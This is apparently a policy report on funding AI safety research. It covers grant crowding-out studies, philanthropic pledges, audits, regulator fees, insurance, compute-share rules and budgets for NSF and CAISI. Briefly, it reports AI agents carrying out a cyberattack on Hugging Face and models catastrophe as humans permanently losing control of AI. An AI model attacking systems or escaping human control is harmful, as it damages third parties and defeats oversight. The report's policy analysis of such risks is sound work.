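Nobody can observe what a company would have spent without a grant. Comparing companies that won grants with companies that didn't is misleading, because officials may pick the strongest applicants or rescue struggling ones. The best studies avoid this problem in different ways, but none of them covers AI.

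### Higher pay instead of more research

Most research spending goes on salaries. Training a physicist takes years, so when a government suddenly pays for more physics, employers compete for the physicists who already exist. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American survey data on wages and found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers.

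Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a magazine column about his work, reports that the data ran from 1968 to 1994 and that civil, mining and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise in pay. This contrast is the main reason to think federal money caused the increase, since a general shortage of engineers would have raised pay in every branch. The evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because civilian demand for aircraft and electronics could also have raised pay in the fields that did more defence work.

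Higher pay also hurts companies that receive no public money. A computer maker has to pay its electrical engineers more when defence contractors bid for them, so it can afford less research of its own. Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what public research money achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. The column's claim that most of the money went into salaries goes further than Goolsbee's estimate, because even if an estimate is 50% too high, two thirds of the measured effect is real. Wolff and Reinthaler (2008), in *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, found a smaller gap. Subsidies led companies to do more research, but spending rose by about 20% more than employment, so a 10% increase in staff came with a 12% increase in spending.

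Governments can reduce this problem by paying for training. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, Romer criticises American policy for subsidising companies' demand for scientists without asking whether universities could supply them.

### Defence research and private spending

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, reached a more favourable result. They studied 26 industries in 26 mostly rich countries from 1987 to 2009, and separately about 12,500 French firms from 1980 to 2015. To separate cause from effect, they relied on defence budgets, which depend more on wars and elections than on the prospects of any one industry. For each industry and year they calculated:

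predicted defence research = national defence research budget × industry's expected share

When the United States increased military research after the attacks of September 2001, for example, this formula predicted a much larger increase in public research money for aerospace than for textiles. If companies' own research then grew faster in aerospace, the public money was probably the cause. But companies could also have done more research because they expected to sell more aircraft to the armed forces. Moretti and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at other military spending, such as equipment and wages, and found no link to private research.

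By one estimate, a 10% increase in public research money raises private research spending in the same industry by about 5% the next year. At average spending levels, that is $6 of private money for each public dollar. In a sample of French firms, each public euro led the firm that received it to spend about €0.85 more of its own money, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

The $6 figure depends heavily on how much companies already spend. In American aerospace in 2002, companies spent $5.3 billion of their own money on research and the government paid for another $4.3 billion, so the same percentage effect implies only about $0.64 of private money for each dollar of defence research. In frontier AI, the same percentage effect gives an absurdly high answer. A 10% increase in the $728.2 million requested for AI at NSF and NIST would cost $73 million, and a 5% response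 from the four large technology companies would be about $37 billion of extra capital spending, or about $500 of private money for each public dollar.

The study also counts only public money for research that companies carry out. When Moretti and colleagues included public money for research in universities and government laboratories, they found no significant effect on private research. That result is more relevant to AI safety, because most public safety money goes to university teams and CAISI.

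Their evidence on pay partly conflicts with Goolsbee's. Research employment rose more than research pay, perhaps because scientists moved in from other industries or countries. But these findings are mostly correlations, and most of the estimates that use defence budgets were too imprecise to settle the matter. One industry can also attract existing researchers more easily than the world can train new ones, and frontier developers already recruit worldwide.

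### Small grants to energy firms

The most convincing causal evidence comes from an Energy Department programme for small firms. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared firms that narrowly won a grant with firms that narrowly missed one. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win, and a separate office sets the number of awards. Firms just above and just below the cut-off should therefore be similar, so later differences between them probably come from the grant.

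*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (Howell 2019) covers more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. The first grant was worth up to $150,000. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an early draft of the 2017 paper, found that this grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Winners also ended up with about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would have had without the grant. Wages rose by about 11%, so part of the benefit went to existing staff, as Goolsbee would expect.

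The second grant, worth up to $1 million, had no significant effect on employment, revenue or wages. There were too few applicants to repeat the comparison around a cut-off, so Howell compared all winners with all losers. That method should make the grants look better than they are, which makes the lack of a significant effect more believable.

The first grant helped cash-poor firms most. It might have worked by showing investors that experts approved of a firm, but Howell thinks this unlikely. In *The effects of R&D grants*, Santoleri et al. tested this explanation on a similar European programme, where some firms received a mark of quality but no money. Those firms did no better afterwards, so the grants probably helped by providing cash.

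Howell also reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that awards seemed to crowd out private money at larger firms that won many of them. In a similar Air Force programme that Howell describes, competitions that let firms propose their own ideas led to more venture capital and more military use of the technology, while competitions on narrowly specified topics had no measurable effect.

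### Public money for capability research

The grants Howell studied worked because the firms lacked cash and investors find new energy technology hard to judge. Frontier developers can raise billions, so a grant for work they already plan would mostly replace their own money. Public money for capabilities is more likely to add to private money if it goes to university teams, open datasets, or classified work with no commercial customers. An AI start-up might also benefit, but investors are so eager to fund AI that many start-ups would find the money elsewhere.

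Public spending is currently too small to have much effect on chip prices or engineers' pay. The first year of Genesis awards cost less than a thousandth of what the four large technology companies plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. Factories can't quickly make many more advanced chips, so a crash programme costing tens of billions would spend some of its money on higher prices and take some of its chips from other customers.

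Crowding in isn't obviously desirable in capability research either. If a public programme led developers to spend more on making models powerful, more safety research would be needed. Moretti and colleagues found that public research in one country tended to increase private research in the same industry abroad. An American programme meant to stay ahead of China could therefore lead Chinese companies to spend more.

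### Public money for safety research

The risk of displacement in safety research depends on the project. A grant for research on stopping models from inventing facts would largely replace company money, because developers already pay for that work. Companies spend much less on research that protects outsiders and never leads to a product, so public money has less to displace there.

Public money could also increase private safety spending by covering costs that developers share. Suppose a test for a hidden dangerous ability costs $5 million to design and $100,000 to run. A small developer would not design it, but might run it if a government laboratory published the method. A worrying result could then lead the developer to pay for a fix. But a company might cut its own testing if it expected the government to find the problems.

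Competition for staff is a bigger concern in safety than in capability work because the safety field is so small. The number of posts in the Institute for Progress's $84 million plan for CAISI is more than a third of the number of people O'Brien and colleagues invited to their survey. Filling those posts with established experts would weaken the universities and non-profits that employ them now. Grants that bring new people into the field would do less damage.

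There is some evidence that the supply of safety researchers can grow. Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, describes a training programme called MATS in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It first gave MATS $250,000 in 2019. MATS began with five fellows and now trains around 100 at a time. It accepts 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Unlike Howell, Coefficient Giving doesn't compare the programme with similar ones that just missed a grant, so MATS's success doesn't show what a typical early grant achieves. But the low acceptance rate suggests that more people would train if there were money for more places.

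### What public researchers need from developers

Private spending also affects what public money can buy. Developers compete with government testers and academics for staff and chips, and they decide who can study their unreleased models.

The pay gap is the easiest to measure. Coefficient Giving writes that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn "millions of dollars a year" working on safety at a large AI company. The proposed new posts at CAISI would pay about $146,000 on average, so a job at $2 million would pay nearly 14 times as much. Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to match the companies' pay either, even though it directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants experts to come to CAISI for "tours of duty" and then leave (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). That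 could bring in people who would never accept a permanent government salary, but it could also leave the centre dependent on testers who expect to return to the companies they are testing.

Donated computing power creates a similar dependence, as NAIRR's credits show. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, donate computing capacity to scientists and universities. These gifts let public money go further, but a university that builds a project around them can't easily replace them with an ordinary grant.

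Dependence on AI developers for access to their models is the hardest kind to remove. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant pays for investigators, but they also need the developer's records of what its agents did. A public agency with ten times the money would also depend on the developer for such records unless it had a legal right to see them.

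### Promises and payments

Developers' charitable funds publish more figures than the companies publish about their in-house safety research, but the largest figures are pledges, often covering many causes at once.

| Funder and purpose | Money granted | Money promised |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety | $157 million in 2025 | – |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes | $7.6 million in 2024; $40.5 million to community groups in 2025 | At least $1 billion in the year from March 2026; $25 billion with no deadline |
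| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, causes not yet chosen | None reported by October 2026 | 5% of Anthropic's shares, worth about $48 billion |
| OpenAI, cyber defence | – | $1 billion of subsidised access to its own tools |

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants to ensure AI ‘benefits all of humanity’* (2026) reports its promises of $1 billion and $25 billion, which cover health and jobs as well as the dangers of AI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists two safety grants the foundation paid in 2024, $1 million to a safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley. Together they equal less than 0.01% of the $25 billion it later promised.

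Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that stockholders still had to approve it and that the company had said little about what it would support. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) puts the fund's value at $48 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year and a tenth of the payments went to AI safety, the field would receive $240 million annually, nine times the request for CAISI. Both percentages are guesses, and the shares could lose much of their value before the fund pays anything out.

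The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) describes OpenAI's pledge as subsidised access to its security tools. That access may help a hospital defend its network, but unlike cash, it can't pay an independent researcher's salary.

Charities have given far more for safety research. Coefficient Giving gave $46 million for technical AI safety in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. The 2025 amount is about 16 times the $10 million that CAISI received for 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online guide to donors from mid-2026, uses a wider definition and puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million. Its figures for all donors total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because donors fund one another. The 2026 total includes $1 billion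 from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive warned in March 2026 that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. If Coefficient Giving's total stayed at its 2025 level, the expected total for all donors would be about $1.2 billion.

Adding recipients' announcements would count more money twice. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the research institute's main supporters, and both are already in the bulletin. The $30 million also consists of commitments made in 2025, and FAR.AI may receive some of that money later.

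### When donors arrive or leave

New donors could lead governments to do less. A member of Congress choosing between funding CAISI and giving a grant to local police could argue that charities already pay for AI safety. A sudden rush of donations would probably also raise pay across the field, making it harder for agencies to hire. But charities can also make public programmes easier to start. Coefficient Giving reports that MATS alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some government institutes. The charity also ran a grant programme jointly with NSF under its old name, Open Philanthropy.

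Private money may also pay for different work. In NBER's summary of her work, Howell describes a study she and four colleagues did of researchers whose federal funding fell at 22 American universities. Some of them turned to company funding. The fall in federal money doubled a researcher's chance of being named on a patent, nearly halved the chance of founding a high-tech start-up, and reduced publications, especially in basic research. Companies usually want to own the results they pay for, while federal agencies typically don't claim ownership. If developers replaced public funders of safety research, rivals and regulators might learn less from it. This is less of a worry with charities that have no product to protect.

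Donors can also leave quickly. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had supported AI safety and other causes through its charitable Future Fund. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Open Philanthropy invited affected groups to apply to it instead, which helped some but made the field more dependent on one donor. Coefficient Giving provided nearly three quarters of the 2025 money in the bulletin.

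The next wave of donations may be just as exposed to a single industry. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the share listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Their wealth would consist largely of AI shares, so a fall in share prices could cut safety funding at many organisations at once. If Coefficient Giving alone halved its AI giving from the 2025 level, the gap would be $200 million, more than seven times the administration's request for CAISI. Congress would struggle to fill that gap within a year because agencies have to prepare their budgets so early.

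## Rules and fees that make developers pay

A government can require developers to pay for more safety work instead of waiting for donors or public funds. If Congress wants $50 million of tests on frontier models, it can appropriate the money and hire testers, or it can require developers to have their models tested at their own expense. A requirement takes most of the cost off the public budget, but not all, because companies deduct such expenses from their taxable profits. At the 21% corporate rate, a profitable developer that spends $10 million on an audit pays $2.1 million less in tax. The government also has to pay for checking that developers comply.

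Requirements work best for checks on a company's own models, because they make the company bear more of the cost of the risks it creates. Public grants are better for research that every developer can use. A law could force a company to fund such research, but the company would have little reason to pick useful projects or publish the results.

### Required tests and audits

A test examines a model, for example by checking whether it will help someone plan a cyberattack, while a compliance audit usually compares what the company did with what the law or its own safety plan requires. A company with a weak plan can therefore pass an audit and still release a dangerous model.

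American states have moved ahead of Congress in regulating AI developers. Tam reports in *United States* that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Developers would probably pay for these audits themselves, as companies normally do for audits of their accounts.

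California has also begun to organise the supply of AI auditors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two new laws. One covers independent organisations that assess models, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to make independent testing compulsory during training, development and deployment.

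The federal government relies on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House group that oversees AI has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The companies will pay for the auditors.

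Requiring audits also doesn't create qualified auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a system of private assessors would have to be built from nothing. It suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). If each of five developers needed a team of 20 specialists, the audits would take 100 people from the small pool that universities and CAISI also hire from.

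### Fees that pay for a regulator

Fees let a government do the checking itself and charge developers for it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviewing new medicines since 1992. A full application cost about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025, whether or not the FDA approved the drug, and companies also pay a yearly fee for approved products. Fees cover about two thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs and, across all the industries it regulates, a little under half of its total budget.

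The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges a little over $300 an hour for most reviews and inspections, plus more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor. The law requires the commission to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities. Fees have covered roughly 85% of its total budget.

Hourly charges make companies with complicated applications pay more, which seems fair, but they also make applicants pay more when a review is slow. A flat fee avoids this problem and makes the bill predictable, though companies with simple applications then subsidise those with complicated ones.

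Neither regulator can spend its fees without approval from Congress. Congress sets the nuclear commission's total budget each year, and the fees offset it. The FDA can collect and spend drug fees only as yearly appropriations allow. During the government shutdown that began in October 2025, it could not accept new drug applications that required a fee. Congress also has to renew the drug fee programme every five years, and the current authority expires in September 2027. The law blocks the drug fees if Congress cuts the FDA's ordinary appropriation below a set level, so Congress cannot use them to replace public money entirely.

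Frontier developers could easily afford similar charges. If five of them split the $84 million annual cost of the Institute for Progress's full plan for CAISI, each would pay $16.8 million. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in less than four hours. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal to fund a new authority with the fees AI companies would pay for their charters. The authority would oversee the companies and manage federal testing. Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has published a framework but not introduced a bill.

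### Compulsory insurance

A law could also require developers to insure themselves against the harm their models cause. The insurer would then have its own reason to examine them, because it would pay for an accident. A premium has roughly two parts:

premium = chance of a claim × size of the claim + insurer's costs and profit

If a developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, its annual insurance premium would be $10 million before the insurer's costs. Better security that halved the chance would cut the premium by $5 million, so the developer would save money if that security cost less than $5 million a year.

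An insured company has less to lose from an accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. Insurers can monitor the company, make it bear part of each loss, charge it more for risky behaviour or refuse to cover it. Some have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged customers to meet requirements superficially and hide information.

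Trout therefore opposes a broad insurance requirement that would cover ordinary accidents, which customers and courts already give companies reasons to prevent. He prefers a narrow one for catastrophes that policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers, would insure a few large companies and would not have to compete by lowering its standards. He would also bar a developer from using an insurer that it owns alone, since the developer would then be covering its losses with its own money.

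American law makes the owners of nuclear reactors share the cost of a large accident. Each large reactor must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every owner can owe up to about $160 million per reactor, even if the accident happened at someone else's plant. This gives owners a good reason to care about each other's safety. But the law also limits the industry's total liability, so the public could still bear the cost of a very large accident.

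The same limit would matter for AI. If a developer had $10 billion of cover and its model contributed to a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, the insurer would pay for 1% of the damage. The premium would reflect only that 1%, so the developer would still have too little reason to prevent the rest. Insurance seems more useful for large cyberattacks than for the worst disasters. Its value also depends on liability law, because an insurer has little to pay if victims can't win a claim against the developer.

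### A required share of computing power

A rule reserving computing power for safety research would shift far more resources than any likely fee. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending on compute and infrastructure, five percentage points of compute would be worth about $2 billion a year, roughly 74 times the administration's 2027 request for CAISI. Gan asks whether that compute should come from customers or from capability research.

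His model has one developer and a regulator. It begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, the developer gets there in 18 months, while its computing power doubles every six months. Capability advances as follows:

pace = research productivity × √(research share × total computing power)

Research productivity rises tenfold over the period because better models help build their successors. Progress is proportional to the square root of the research share, so halving that share slows progress by only 29%. The next table applies this equation to several ways of dividing the computing power.

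| Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Months to the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 18.0 |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 18.0 |
| 45% | 10% | 45% | 18.6 |
| 25% | 30% | 45% | 22.1 |

Doubling the safety share delays the endpoint by about 18 days if the increase comes out of capability research. Taking it from customers instead causes no delay but leaves them with less service.

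In the model, a catastrophe means that people permanently lose control of AI. Each month that a capable AI system is in use adds risk, and so does each step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new step, but it also lengthens the exposure at each level. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe without reducing customers' service by more than a set amount or delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months.

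Gan's main result is that the better source of computing power depends on whether customers can use the developer's chips after the endpoint, when capability research no longer needs them. If customers can use them at once, their share rises from 45% to 95%. A delay then harms customers a lot, so they are better off giving up some service earlier. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, a delay harms customers little, and capability research should give up computing power too. In the baseline, the answer changes when customers' later share is 63.5%.

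The less computing power customers have left, the more each further cut hurts them. Gan therefore finds that a regulator wanting much more safety research should take more of the computing power for it from capability research. When customers can lose services worth 34.5% of what they would have received during the period, taking computing power from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, whatever happens to the chips later. Gan also finds that safety research using customers' computing power should start early, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risk.

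Where the computing power comes from matters less at the baseline budget, which takes about two months of service from customers. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking computing power only from customers reduces the chance to 51%. The best policy Gan tested that also slows capability research reduces it by less than one additional percentage point. These figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

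Real developers may differ from the baseline. Gan cites one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. He calculates that capability research becomes the cheaper source once its share passes about 64%, even if customers can use all the chips later. But the 73% includes safety research and internal use. Tom's Hardware's estimate for Anthropic implies about 66%, and subtracting a few points for safety research would bring that below the threshold.

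Enforcement is a bigger problem than choosing the funding source. An inspector can measure how much computing power a company uses, and a cloud provider can tell whether its chips are training a model or serving customers, but it is much harder to tell safety research from capability research. A developer could meet a 10% target for safety research by relabelling the work that makes its models follow instructions.

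### Three bills in Congress

Three bills on frontier AI would combine some of these instruments. The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Its main provisions include civil penalties and emergency powers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

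Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the older FRONTIER Act in July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the original version would let the Commerce Department license independent assessors and suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan has since revised the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the new version adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

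The table shows the status of the bills on 4 December 2026. The row on who would probably pay is inferred from who does the testing.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Discussion draft | Announced on 3 December | Summary published on 19 November |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
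| Who would probably pay for tests | Government, unless it charges a fee | Developers | Developers |
| Power to block a model | Commerce Secretary can block release | No release without approval | Government can block dangerous models |
| Federal safety standards | Binding | Licence required | None binding |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, partly because government staff would test models before companies used them, even internally. That would give government testers the access that funding alone can't secure, but it would put more of the cost on the public budget. MONITOR and FRONTIER would need fewer government testers. But FRONTIER has no binding federal standards, so a company could pay for an assessment without having to meet a federal pass mark.

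SAFE also comes closest to regulating computing power. It would let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Those inputs include computing power, so CAISI could presumably cap the amount used for capability research. The developer might then use the spare chips to serve customers, unless CAISI also required it to use them for safety. Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after enactment, but the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

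Hashim and colleagues don't give the sums that the bills would authorise. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the June draft from which FRONTIER grew would provide CAISI with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That is nearly four times the administration's request and would more than cover the Institute for Progress's full plan. Axios says the draft would "appropriate" the money, but a bill of this kind would normally only authorise it.

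Penalties also affect whether a power to block is effective. The separate AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in under five hours. A developer that expected to win a large market by ignoring the order might treat the fine as a business cost.

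### Captured regulators and small firms

Capture happens when a regulator or auditor comes to serve the industry it should be checking. An auditor that depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic has proposed a partial remedy in a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that laboratories could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That would rule out a bonus for a good report, but a laboratory could still replace a strict evaluator the following year. It would be safer if developers paid into a common fund and the regulator assigned the evaluators.

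Evaluators also need evidence the company can't alter afterwards. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) welcomes the FRONTIER Act but argues that oversight will begin too late unless companies record events as they happen and an independent party verifies the records.

Fee-funded regulators face a different pressure, which is to decide by a deadline. The FDA negotiates its review deadlines with drug companies each time the fees come up for renewal. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. Even so, an AI regulator would be wise to accept developers' fees without promising a decision date in return.

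Developers can also influence the law. Anthropic drafted a proposal under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

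The burden on small firms depends mostly on who has to comply. A $5 million audit would equal about 8% of revenue for a start-up that brings in $60 million, but less than 0.02% for Anthropic. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that the July bill covered companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with further tiers based on AI development spending over the previous three years.

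Few small firms can afford a training run of that size today. As chips get cheaper, more will be able to, and the spending tiers will matter more. Fees can also include exemptions, as when the FDA waives the fee for a small company's first drug application. A requirement set as a share of computing power adjusts automatically to a company's size. Compulsory insurance could be hard on a start-up whose risks no insurer knows how to price.

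### When the budget is hostile

Cutting a regulator's budget can weaken a rule without repealing it. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that a requirement for CAISI to test models before release would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Budget cuts could weaken SAFE in the same way because its evaluators work for the government.

The effect of underfunding reviewers depends on whether developers can release a model without a completed review. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so Congress could weaken the law by underfunding the reviewers. Under MONITOR, a model can't be released without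 approval, so cutting the licensing staff would delay the developers' products. Developers would then have a strong reason to ask Congress for more reviewers, although an administration could instead tell the remaining staff to approve everything.

Cutting the budget of a regulator funded by fees saves taxpayers little, which makes cuts harder to justify, but Congress can still refuse to let the regulator spend the money. Some financial regulators avoid annual appropriations. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, draws its money from the Federal Reserve. That didn't protect it in 2025, when its acting director declined to request the next payment and Congress later cut its funding cap by almost half.

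Duties on companies depend less on federal money. Once Illinois requires audits, developers must hire an auditor whether or not Congress funds CAISI, though the state still needs staff to enforce the law. A federal statute could override such duties, and the July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new obligations on third-party audits. None of the three bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could go ahead with its audits in 2028.

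## How an agreed budget can fail to arrive

Congress can agree to pay for research and then not provide the money. The law authorises more than twice as much funding for the National Science Foundation as Congress appropriates. CAISI, the federal testing centre, has support in both parties, and the administration has asked to more than double its budget, but its yearly appropriation has stayed at about $10 million since 2024. Most of the shortfall in both cases arose before Congress passed a spending law, but delaying or withholding funds afterwards can add to it.

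### NSF and the $81 billion

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated $52.7 billion, mostly for chip factories, so the Commerce Department could award money without waiting for another vote. The act also authorised $81 billion for NSF over five years, but left later Congresses to appropriate it.

| Fiscal year | Authorised for NSF ($ billion) | Appropriated ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 9.9 |
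| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.1 |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.75 |
| 2027 | 18.9 | Not enacted by 1 December 2026 |

Over the first four years, NSF received about $25 billion less than the act authorised, a shortfall that required no repeal. In 2023 Congress and President Biden ended a dispute over the government's borrowing limit by capping annual spending for two years. Under the cap, NSF's budget could grow only if other spending shrank, and in 2024 it fell by 8%.

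The Trump administration has since asked for much deeper cuts. Its 2026 request for the science agencies, chiefly NASA and NSF, was $22.7 billion, 33% less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Congress refused, and the final law gave NSF $8.75 billion. An early Senate Appropriations Committee bill would have given it $9 billion. The law passed 397–28 in the House and 82–15 in the Senate, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* by the budget tracker fedbudgetguy.

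The administration then made almost the same request for 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* puts it at $22.8 billion, 31.3% below the 2026 level. Comparing the two years' figures shows that Congress had cut the science agencies by only about 2% in 2026.

For NSF alone, the 2027 request is 79% below the authorised sum. Both appropriations committees would provide far more than the administration wants:

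| | NSF ($ million) | NIST ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted for 2026 | 8,750 | 1,847 |
| Administration's request for 2027 | 3,963 | 854 |
| House committee bill, May 2026 | 7,000 | About 1,000 |
| Senate committee draft, November 2026 | 8,800 | 1,100 |

COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) puts the House figure for NSF at 20% below the 2026 level and 77% above the request. The Senate figures come from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. NIST's 2026 total includes $663 million for one-time projects that members of Congress added. Without those projects, the total is about $1,184 million, which is why Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) describes the House figure for NIST as a cut of only $160 million.

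The House Science Committee cites an NSF estimate that the request would reduce the share of competitive proposals the agency funds from 18% to 7%. Researchers would then write about fourteen proposals for every one funded, up from five or six. NSF also gives slightly higher figures, 19% and 8%, probably because it counts awards differently.

The success rate falls faster than the budget because some costs don't shrink. The administration would cut research and education by 58% but raise spending on NSF's staff and operations by 1.3%. If the success rate changed linearly with the total budget, the House figure would bring it to about 14% and the Senate figure would keep it at about 18%. Even the present rate excludes a lot of good work. In 2021, when there was less competition for NSF's money, its director testified that it funded only half of the proposals worth funding.

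### CAISI's first three years

NSF's authorisation is far larger than its appropriation, whereas CAISI has no authorisation of its own. President Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST set it up under its general powers. Congress first allowed up to $10 million for it in the 2024 spending law. A full-year stopgap kept most agencies at the 2024 level in fiscal 2025, and the 2026 law again allowed CAISI up to $10 million.

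Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became the institute's first director in February 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. Kelly left in February 2025, shortly after President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

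The next year was more turbulent:

| Month in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Chris Fall replaced him |
| May | The Commerce Department took down web pages about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI |
| June | The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models |
| July | Fall resigned after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head |
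| October | The White House planned to take over the supervision of three senior officials |
| November | CAISI still had no permanent director |

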